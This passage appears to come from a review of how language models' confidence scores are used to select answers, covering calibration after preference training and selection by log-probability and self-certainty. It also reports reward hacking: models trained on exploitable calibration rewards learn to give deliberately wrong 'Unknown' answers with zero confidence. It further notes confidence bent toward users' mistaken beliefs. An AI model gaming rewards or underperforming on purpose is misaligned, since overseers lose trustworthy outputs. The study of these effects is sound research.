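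In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) removed most of the clues that question difficulty gives about whether an answer is right. They asked two older models, Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B, each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. They then trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the hidden states, to classify the answers as right or wrong. Its average accuracy was between 55.5% and 59.4%, depending on the model and layer, where guessing would give about 50%. The same kind of probe had averaged 83% at its best layer on an earlier set of true and false statements, many of which were as easy to reject as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34".

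The probe used one cutoff for all questions, so this test is an imperfect measure of how well it ranks answers to the same question. If its scores were generally higher for some questions than for others, it could rank the answers to each question correctly and still classify many of them wrongly. The result may therefore understate how well hidden states can be used to select correct answers.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a reason to expect weak results. Hidden states predicted correctness at most three percentage points better than features of the question alone, but they predicted whether a model would decline to answer or make something up 7.4 points better than the wording of the question did. The model's computation must contain its decision to decline, but the model can write an answer without representing whether it is true, because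 that depends on the world.

### Where confidence ranks answers usefully

Confidence is most useful when two traces have clearly different scores. For one model on MATH, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the wider the gap, the more often the higher-scoring trace was right. Confidence helps less at the top of a large pool, where the leading scores are usually close together.

Low confidence also tends to accompany some visible faults in the reasoning. Two doctoral students, who didn't know the scores or the correct answers, reviewed 90 responses to MMLU-Pro questions. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. Low confidence was strongly associated with skipped calculations and final answers that weren't among the options, but not with hesitation between several options. The researchers had chosen questions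 on which weighting the votes by confidence changed whether the final answer was right, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary questions.

How well confidence picks the right answer also depends on which part of the trace it is measured over. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four scores on five open reasoning models, using AIME and GPQA-Diamond. For every model, all four scores were better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Information about the question's difficulty appeared early in the trace, while information about whether the answer was right was weaker and concentrated near the end. For four of the models, confidence measured over only the final answer's tokens ranked answers to the same question best.

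That last result depends on the score. Zhou and colleagues used the gap in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. Althoubi had found that when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, a higher log-probability for the final answer predicted that the answer was wrong. The model matters too. In the comparison of whole traces, all four scores were close to chance at ranking answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but did comparatively well on Gemma 4-E4B, a small Google model.

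*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports one of the better results from hidden states. In a model that passes its input through the same layers several times, a probe ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.740, before the model had stated either answer. However, the test had only 73 pairs, and in a second set of 237 pairs, the answer came later in the right trace 78% of the time. The probe may have been detecting how close the model was to answering rather than whether the answer would be right.

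### Mathematics and factual recall

The measurements don't show that confidence ranks answers clearly better in mathematics than on factual questions. This is surprising because a wrong calculation often leaves evidence in the trace, such as a missing step or two results that disagree, while a wrong name or date may leave none. The best confidence score in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, which mostly covered mathematics and reasoning, ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly, close to the probe's AUROCs of 0.650 and 0.637 on factual questions. The difference between two factual benchmarks was larger: for Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.743 on TriviaQA and 0.561 on SimpleQA.

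Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation have higher average confidence than words. On math problems, a trace with more formulas and less explanation can therefore score higher whether or not its answer is right.

Xi and colleagues tried one probe on both kinds of question. They trained it on TriviaQA, then applied it without adjustment to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Its ranking transferred, with a pooled AUROC of 0.864, but its calibration error rose to 0.398 because it was trained on questions that Qwen3-14B got right 73% of the time, and the model got 94% of the MATH-500 problems right. The AUROC was computed over all traces together, however, so much of it could again have come from separating easy problems from hard ones.

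## What preference training does to confidence

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations and then apply preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the compared pairs without a reward model. Both methods change the token probabilities from which most confidence scores are computed, so a high log-probability may partly reflect how much people like an answer.

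### Calibration before and after tuning

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options by letter. After RLHF, the same family of models looked very poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests, though Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that temperature can't fix. OpenAI saw a similar change in GPT-4 in 2023. On part of MMLU, the pretrained model's confidence in each option generally matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match much worse. The two versions still did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried.

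More recent open models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base models with their tuned versions on MMLU:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
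| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The chat format accounts for little of the increase in calibration error. When the researchers gave the tuned models the same plain prompt as the base models, the tuned models' error was still 0.13 higher on average. Using the chat format added another 0.03.

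These tuned models had been through several kinds of training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating it in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. They sampled 50 responses per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. The base model and the version fine-tuned only on example conversations were better calibrated than the third version, which had also gone through DPO and was significantly miscalibrated.

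Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to its favourite answer on a set of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its loss by moving some of that probability to other answers. Pretraining therefore tends to correct such errors, at least when the model can predict its own answer before it starts writing, but training for reward has no similar mechanism.

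Written reasoning also worsened calibration, but it did not always make models overconfident. On GSM8K, base models that reasoned first were underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples.

### Inflated confidence and changed order

A model can become more confident without changing which answer it ranks first. Suppose a base model gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the first is correct. Training might sharpen the whole distribution by raising each probability to the power 2.5 and rescaling. Or it might increase the share of one wrong option, for example by multiplying its probability by $e^2$ (about 7.4) before rescaling.

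| | Right option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sharpened | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Sharpened, then temperature 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Option A favoured | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Option A favoured, then temperature 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Sharpening the model's probabilities keeps the right option first, and a temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly. When training favours the wrong option, A, the same temperature lowers the model's confidence in A from 0.76 to 0.53. This may improve calibration, but selection still returns A.

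Temperature can change the ranking of whole traces because it rescales each token's distribution separately. Suppose two tokens both have a probability of 0.5. One has a single alternative, also at 0.5, while the other has 1,000 alternatives at 0.0005 each. At a temperature of 2, the token with one alternative stays at 0.5, but the other falls to 0.03. A trace can therefore move up or down the ranking for reasons unrelated to whether its answer is right.

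Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, made this adjustment more flexible with a trained method that predicts a separate temperature for each token. They report that it improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more on three benchmarks for models trained with RLHF. But changing the temperature can't change which token is most probable at a given position.

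Accuracy figures show that tuning does more than sharpen a model's probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted the most probable option as the model's answer, so sharpening alone would have left accuracy unchanged. With the same plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The top option must therefore have changed on at least 3.7% of questions on average, more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong. GPT-4's unchanged exam average could reflect pure sharpening or gains and losses that cancelled out. Both results are for single-letter answers and may not hold for long traces.

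### How reward enters the log-probability

Preference training usually balances two aims: a high reward and a small distance from the original model. Let $r(y)$ be the reward for trace $y$, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the pull towards the original model. For one question, the training objective is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{original}}(y)}\right].$$

The sum of the $\beta$ terms is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. To find the best $p$, define

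$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_{\text{original}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $p = p^*$, so the ideal tuned model is $p^*$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p_{\text{tuned}}(y) = \log p_{\text{original}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

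Since $Z$ is the same for every trace of a question, it doesn't affect their order. Ranking traces by the tuned model's log-probability is therefore the same as ranking them by the original model's log-probability plus the reward divided by $\beta$.

Suppose a correct answer leads a wrong one by 3 nats (units of natural logarithm), which makes it about 20 times as probable. If people prefer the wrong answer's style and its reward is 0.5 higher, tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ moves the wrong answer up 5 nats relative to the correct one, making it about 7 times as probable. If these are the only two answers, the correct one falls from 95% of samples to 12%. With ten samples, tuning changes most-confident selection from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong. With $\beta = 1$, the same reward gap would have reduced the correct answer's lead by only 0.5 nats, to 2.5.

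Dividing a trace's log-probability by its length doesn't remove the effect, because equally long traces keep the same order. If the lengths differ, the average log-probability may rank the traces differently than the total does. The formula doesn't determine rankings by entropy or self-certainty, because those also depend on the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write.

Real training only approximates this ideal. It stops after a limited number of steps and uses a small sample of possible questions and answers, so the model has to generalise to the rest. The formula is therefore better at predicting which traces will gain than how many nats they will gain.

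### Confident wording and lost variety

The reward term can improve or damage selection, depending on which responses the reward model scores highly. Leng and colleagues (2024), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one open reward model scored plain statements highest, with an average of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with an expression of certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones.

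Training against such a reward model could further raise the probability of "Adam and Eve ate an apple" relative to a hedged answer that correctly says the Bible names no fruit. The size of the effect is unclear because it depends on $\beta$, and a sensible $\beta$ depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward model's scores. Raising the temperature may not help, since *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that language models were more likely to express certainty than doubt even at the maximum temperature.

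*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that RLHF can also make a model adjust its confidence to match the user's beliefs. If a question contains a mistaken belief, traces that accept it may then receive higher confidence scores than traces that correct it.

Preference training can also make samples less varied. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a related explanation of overconfidence, "preference collapse", in which a model's probability shifts toward preferred answers and away from alternatives that may be correct. This lowers coverage and also damages the ranking. If the reward gap in the two-answer example is 1 instead of 0.5, the correct answer's share falls to about 0.09%, and a pool of 100 samples contains it only 9% of the time, so even a perfect selector would fail on most attempts.

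Training can restore some variety. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on prompts that ask for samples from mathematical distributions. When asked for open-ended random outputs, the models used 10 to 100 times as many different first tokens as before. This helps random generation, but more varied answers raise coverage on factual questions only if some of the additional answers are right.

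### Training on verified answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the learned reward model with a check of the final answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one, the formula adds $1/\beta$ to the log-probability of every correct trace. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is 10 nats, enough to raise the share of correct traces from 1% to 99.6%. Because this reward depends on correctness, ranking by log-probability should improve. However, the check is available only during training, so on new questions the model has to generalise from the answers that the check accepted.

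Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way, using GRPO, and tested it on five sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Average over five sets | Token probabilities, before | Token probabilities, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
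| Error in overconfident bins | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The model answered less accurately when it also had to state its confidence, so accuracy differs between the two kinds of confidence. Overall calibration error fell, partly because accuracy rose towards the model's already high confidence. But where the token probabilities were overconfident, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew. (Some of these gaps exceed the overall error, which is impossible under the formula Ma and colleagues give, so they probably averaged over the overconfident bins alone.) On the AIME 2024 problems, mean token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

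The lower AUROC is a warning sign for selection, but it is pooled across problems, so it doesn't show whether the ranking within each problem got worse.

A binary reward does not train a model to state its confidence accurately, because the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one whether the model states 51% or 99%. After training, stated confidence ranked traces barely better than chance, even when the traces came from a mix of easy and hard problems.

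Ma and colleagues also argue that overconfidence is built into this kind of training. They state as a theorem that without a term that encourages variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct trace. This is too strong, because any mixture of correct traces earns the maximum reward, including one that gives two traces a probability of 0.5 each. The reward therefore allows a collapse onto one trace but doesn't require it. If training also penalizes moving away from the original model, the optimal model keeps the relative frequencies of the correct traces unchanged.

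### Guessing instead of declining

Most benchmarks reward guessing too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites the argument that when "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, a model can only gain by guessing.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures how often models guess. Its hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In September 2026, the rate was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Astra was no less accurate than Sol.

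These figures measure willingness to answer, not token confidence. A model could learn to decline more often without changing how it ranks its remaining answers. Declining could even make most-confident selection less accurate, because "I don't know" is a short, common phrase and may have a higher average log-probability than a correct answer from the same pool.

### Attempts to restore calibration

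Some ways of reducing overconfidence don't change the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", and 27 when it was measured by verbal ratings such as "very high". Presenting every answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence, but if it lowers all the scores for a question equally, choosing the most confident answer still selects the same trace.

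Asking a model for a percentage is an unreliable alternative to using its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. But in the newer tests on MMLU, the tuned models' stated percentages in chat format had calibration errors between 0.41 and 0.71, well above those of their token probabilities. The newer tests were harsher because they asked about all four options, three of which are wrong.

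A more direct way to change the ranking is to score each trace with the base model, which in the ideal case removes the reward term and restores the original order. This requires access to the base model's weights and brings back its bias toward short text and common mistakes. It would be a poor choice after training on verified answers, because it would remove the information that verification added.

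Another approach is to reward accurate stated confidence during training. A method called RLCR, from Damani and colleagues, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence $c$ from the reward for correctness. A general version multiplies this penalty by $k$, so a correct answer earns $1 - k(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-kc^2$. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is highest when it states $c = p$, and comes to

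$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

With $k = 1$, as in RLCR, the expected reward is $p^2$, so it always rises with the chance of being right. With $k = 2$, it is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The model can then do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which gets a reward of zero.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models learn to exploit such rewards. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on two sets of math problems, BigMath and DeepMath, and on HotpotQA-Modified, whose questions are about a set of documents with two removed at random. They also tried a logarithmic penalty, which makes a deliberately wrong answer worthwhile whenever $p$ is below about 0.65.

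| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.210 | 0.419 | 0.323 |
| Squared penalty, $k = 1$ | 0.632 | 0.203 | 0.398 | 0.312 |
| Squared penalty, $k = 2$ | 0.530 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.319 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 0.202 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.275 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the exploitable rewards caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on the hard questions, as expected from the incentive. The trained model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A model that always did this would be perfectly calibrated, but its sampled answers would include no correct ones to select.

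The incentive alone doesn't predict how much damage training will do. With $k = 2$, accuracy hardly changed on BigMath's hard problems, which the model answered correctly less than a third of the time, but it fell to almost zero even on DeepMath's easy problems.

RLCR avoids this incentive, but Ma and colleagues found that its average accuracy on the five mathematics sets was 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for ordinary GRPO. Most of this difference comes from asking for a confidence statement, because the GRPO model's accuracy fell to 57.4% when it had to give one. When both models had to state their confidence, the gap was larger on AIME 2024, where GRPO scored 40.0% and RLCR scored 32.8%.

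The paper's own method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens separately for matching a target. The target combines whether the trace is right with the share of right traces among eight attempts at the same problem. Including that share makes training more stable, but it is the same for all eight traces, so the model can't learn from it which of them to prefer. DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and reduced the calibration error to 0.128. Its AUROC of 0.914 on AIME 2024 is again a pooled figure.

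## Measured accuracy as selection on confidence gets stronger

As the number of samples grows, up to 64, the accuracy of the most confident answer usually rises quickly and then levels off. With some confidence scores, accuracy peaks and then declines, mostly by a few percentage points. The decline is much larger when researchers train a model to be more confident.

### Self-certainty and other scores up to 64 samples

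Kang and colleagues drew 64 traces per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and chose the most confident from subsets of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. They first used LiveBench-Math, which was released after the model, so its questions were less likely to be in the training data. They compared self-certainty with perplexity, entropy, the exponential of entropy, and a Gini score, which sums the squared probabilities in each next-token distribution. They used the same traces for every score and averaged the results over five repetitions. With self-certainty, accuracy kept improving at 32 and 64 samples, while with the other scores it levelled off or declined after 16.

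The table adds GSM8K, MATH and CRUXEval, which asks a model to predict the output of short Python programs. "First answer" means the first trace with a readable answer, which is roughly N = 1. The larger N is 32 for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the other benchmarks.

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Perplexity, N = 8 | Perplexity, larger N | Self-certainty, N = 8 | Self-certainty, larger N | Majority vote, N = 8 | Majority vote, larger N |
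|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.66 | 20.44 | 18.32 | 20.87 | 22.01 | 22.50 | 26.25 |
| GSM8K | 82.08 | 87.01 | 87.81 | 87.32 | 88.90 | 89.42 | 90.99 |
| MATH | 49.08 | 53.34 | 51.96 | 54.63 | 56.70 | 58.60 | 63.40 |
| CRUXEval | 42.93 | 44.67 | 45.10 | 45.38 | 45.83 | 47.58 | 50.42 |

With selection by perplexity, accuracy rises and then falls on two of the four benchmarks as the number of samples grows. On LiveBench-Math, about three quarters of the gain over the first answer is lost by 32 samples. On MATH, about a third is lost by 64. On GSM8K and CRUXEval, accuracy is still slightly higher with 64 samples than with 8.

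Accuracy with self-certainty doesn't decline on any of the four benchmarks, but its gains shrink quickly. On MATH, increasing the number of samples from 1 to 8 adds about 5.5 percentage points. Another three doublings, from 8 to 64, add only 2.1 points, while majority voting gains 4.8 over the same range. The tables give no error bars, so the smallest changes, such as the 0.45 points on CRUXEval, could be noise. The results are also averages over many questions, so a slow rise could combine gains on some questions with losses on others.

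A separately trained scorer isn't always safer. On CRUXEval, choosing answers with a reward model that scores whole answers gave 42.00% accuracy with 8 samples and 39.62% with 64, both below the accuracy of the first answer. With a reward model that scores each reasoning step, accuracy rose from 47.53% to 48.61%.

Accuracy also kept rising when self-certainty was used to select answers from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In a single run on medium-difficulty MATH problems, it was 83.29% with 4 samples, 83.73% with 16 and 84.08% with 64. Majority voting rose from 83.64% to 87.62% over the same range. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where voting doesn't apply, selecting by self-certainty raised Llama's accuracy from 18.14% for a random sample to 21.21% with 8 samples and 21.90% with 64.

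It is less clear why self-certainty holds up better. An early version of the paper by Kang and colleagues describes the self-certainty of both right and wrong answers as roughly normally distributed, with a higher mean for right ones. If the two groups had equal spreads on every problem, accuracy would keep rising, as in the bell-curve model. But the paper's histograms combine traces from many problems. Self-certainty generally falls as problems get harder, for right and wrong answers alike, so some of the gap between the two groups comes from problem difficulty, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same problem.

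### Length and missing answers

Kang and colleagues found that every score except self-certainty tended to be higher for longer responses, even after dividing by length. Perplexity also ranked responses without an answer high, whereas self-certainty ranked them low. Many of these responses had stopped early or fallen into repetition.

The accuracy figures leave out this second problem, because the researchers removed traces without a readable answer before selecting. Without this filter, accuracy when selecting by perplexity would probably have fallen further than the table shows. The self-certainty results depend less on the filter, because traces without an answer would rarely have had the top score.

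### When a rare answer beats a common one

The sharpest fall in the paper comes from a different rule, which groups traces by final answer, averages the self-certainty in each group, and returns the answer with the highest average. On MATH, its accuracy dropped from 46.92% with 8 samples to 32.94% with 64. Choosing the single most confident trace from the same samples improved over that range, so the problem is the averaging.

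One of the paper's examples shows how this happens. A shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price, so the total is $64. The model gave six answers:

| Answer | Self-certainty of each trace | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 17.13 | 17.13 |
| 64 | 16.94, 16.36 | 16.65 |
| 50 | 16.21, 16.13, 15.87 | 16.07 |

The answer 12.5 came from cutting the price again for each new glass. It appeared in only one trace, so its average was that trace's high score. The right answer's best trace scored nearly as high, but its second trace lowered the average. Choosing the most confident trace also fails in this case, as does a majority vote, which returns 50.

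The averaging rule gets worse with more samples because each additional rare answer is another chance for an extreme score, while the average for a common answer varies less. Suppose half the traces give the right answer, the other half each give a different wrong one, and all scores come from the same normal distribution. With eight samples, the right answer has the average of four scores, and the best of the four wrong answers is typically about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean. The rule picks the right answer 11% of the time. With 64 samples, the best of 32 wrong answers is typically 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, while the right answer's average is rarely more than 0.4 above it. The rule picks the right answer less than once in a million attempts.

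Choosing the single most confident trace would be right half the time at both sample sizes. A common answer has more chances to include the most confident trace, but averaging removes this advantage. Accuracy on MATH fell much less than in this example, partly because wrong answers also repeat. Adding up the scores instead of averaging them gave 59.06% and 63.51%, almost the same as a majority vote, because the scores are so close together that the sum mostly reflects the number of traces.

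### Selection by likelihood

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, had earlier studied selection by sequence log-probability. They call it sharpening, because it concentrates a model's output on the responses that the model already finds most probable. Let $y^*$ be the most probable response to question $x$. How many samples it takes to find $y^*$ depends on a coverage coefficient,

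$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(y^* \mid x)}\right],$$

which differs from coverage in the sense of pass@N because it concerns the most probable response, not a correct one.

Choose any threshold $M$. By Markov's inequality, $p(y^* \mid x)$ is below $1/M$ on at most a share $C/M$ of questions. On the others, $N = M\log(1/\eta)$ samples all miss $y^*$ with probability at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^N \le e^{-N/M} = \eta.$$

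If $C = 100$, setting $M = 2{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.05$ gives about 6,000 samples. With that many samples, selection returns the most probable response at least 95% of the time on at least 95% of questions. Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns to return $y^*$ from samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to $C$.

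This guarantee covers finding the most probable response, so it is useful only if that response is good. On the question about Adam and Eve, it would guarantee the wrong answer. It is also impractical for long reasoning. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole trace has probability of about $10^{-23}$. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is demanding and give a weaker version for responses that are nearly the most probable.

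The experiments tested seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several of Microsoft's small Phi models, on six tasks covering mathematics, logic and college science, using temperature 1 and up to 50 samples. Selection beat a single random sample for every model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, it improved every model on at least one task and improved at least one model on every task, but some combinations did worse.

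Accuracy and log-probability usually levelled off by 10 or 20 samples. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, for two reasons. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, were too weak for their log-probabilities to be a useful guide. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, selection favoured short responses that skipped the written reasoning. Compared with selecting on total log-probability, dividing it by response length generally gave larger gains over greedy decoding, as did majority voting.

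For every model and task, a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones also had log-probabilities above any given cutoff. If this held within each question, choosing the most confident trace could never be less accurate than choosing one at random, because the traces above any cutoff would be right at least as often as the average trace. Accuracy could still peak and then fall part of the way back toward that of a random trace. However, the researchers compared the distributions across whole datasets, so even this limited guarantee may fail on individual questions.

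### Whether the most confident trace reasons better

In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of the reasoning instead of the final answer. They drew 16 traces per problem from nine open models on six benchmarks. For 50 questions per model and benchmark, they compared the most confident trace with a random one from the other 15. GPT-4o-mini, which was given the correct answer, rated each trace for consistency, logical flow, usefulness and factual accuracy, and the researchers converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1.

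The table gives the difference in rating between the most confident trace and the random one. It also gives the accuracy of a model's most confident traces as the cutoff gets stricter.

| Model | Difference in reasoning rating | Accuracy, top 50% | Top 30% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.076 | 61.8% | 65.5% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +0.050 | 74.6% | 75.8% | 77.1% |
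| Qwen3-4B | +0.035 | 64.2% | 65.8% | 68.0% |
| Phi-4 | +0.022 | 49.9% | 49.7% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.033 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −0.035 | 56.6% | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.092 | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| Gemma-7B | −0.123 | 24.7% | 22.2% | 15.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | −0.134 | 80.8% | 81.8% | 79.3% |

For five of the nine models, the most confident trace was less well reasoned than a random one. Accuracy often followed a different pattern. Stricter confidence cutoffs raised accuracy for two of those five models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell steadily for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Gemma-7B, and rose and then fell for Phi-4-Reasoning.

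These accuracy figures are weaker evidence about selection because the cutoffs apply to traces pooled from all the problems in a benchmark, so the figures partly reflect differences between problems. The selection pressure is also modest, since traces in the top 10% have an average percentile of 95, the same as the average for the most confident of 19 samples.

The Phi-4-Reasoning result clearly occurs because many of the model's most confident traces contain a short, correct solution followed by thousands of characters of repetition. In one, the model calculates that someone who reads a 249-page book in three days reads 83 pages a day, then repeatedly writes "I'll produce final answer". The trace contains the right answer, so a filter for missing answers would keep it.

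A loop can raise the confidence score that Pathak and colleagues used, which averages the probabilities of the least likely tenth of a trace's tokens. For a 300-token solution, the score averages 30 tokens. If a loop then adds 2,700 highly predictable tokens, the score averages 300 tokens, which can include the whole solution, even its easy parts, so the average rises.

The ratings have limits too. Human reviewers' scores were within one point of GPT-4o-mini's, on a five-point scale, 78% of the time. The paper's new measure, the average rating of a model's most confident traces, still predicted whether selection improves reasoning when a second AI judge rated the traces, but the correlation was moderate (0.37, compared with 0.49 for the original judge).

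### Recent tests and larger pools

When Xi and colleagues used their hidden-state probe to select answers from Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, accuracy was 77.8% with both 16 and 32 samples, although coverage rose from 86.0% to 87.9%. Sarkar and Baichoo's test of average log-probability on gpt-6-luna showed a small gain by 64 samples.

*Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) found a decline at fewer samples in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it from left to right. Choosing the most confident of ten samples was often less accurate than choosing the most confident of three, but the accuracy of majority voting with one of these models, LLaDA, rose on GSM8K from 74.3% with three samples to 79.4% with ten. The paper concludes that selection on confidence doesn't benefit from additional samples. Two sample sizes aren't enough to establish that in general,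 and diffusion models compute confidence differently from the models in the other studies.

Zhou and colleagues went well past 64 samples, to 256 traces per question. Choosing the trace with the highest self-certainty gave the right answer 73.85% of the time. A vote weighted by rank on the same score reached 79.63%, so the other traces contained useful information. This result is for a single sample size, so the accuracy of choosing one trace could have been rising slowly, level, or already past its peak at 256.

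These studies therefore barely test the most important range of sample counts. Even if accuracy is still rising at 64 samples, a rare group of wrong traces could still be selected most often by 1,000.

### Training a model to be confident

Training can favor confident answers much more strongly than selection can. The mildest form is to select confident answers and train the model to imitate them. Huang and colleagues trained models on the most probable of 50 responses to each prompt. Compared with greedy decoding, this improved Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by a relative 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose combinations of models and datasets that had already done well under selection, and reported the best point in each training run.

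*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* used self-certainty as the reward in reinforcement learning, with no correct answers at all. For each problem in the MATH training set, the model wrote seven solutions, and training made the more confident ones more likely. This table compares Qwen2.5-3B before training, after training on correctness, and after training on self-certainty:

| Benchmark | Before | Trained on correctness | Trained on self-certainty |
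|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correctness on mathematics, and better on two programming benchmarks that weren't part of the training. Part of the improvement may come from learning to follow instructions and finish answers, since the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B produced mostly repetitive nonsense before training.

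The result depended on how the researchers optimized self-certainty. In one version, they adjusted the model's weights directly to increase it. Accuracy rose at first, and then the model collapsed. The gradient helps to explain why. If $z_k$ is the raw score that the network gives token $k$ before converting scores to probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{self-certainty}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{V},$$

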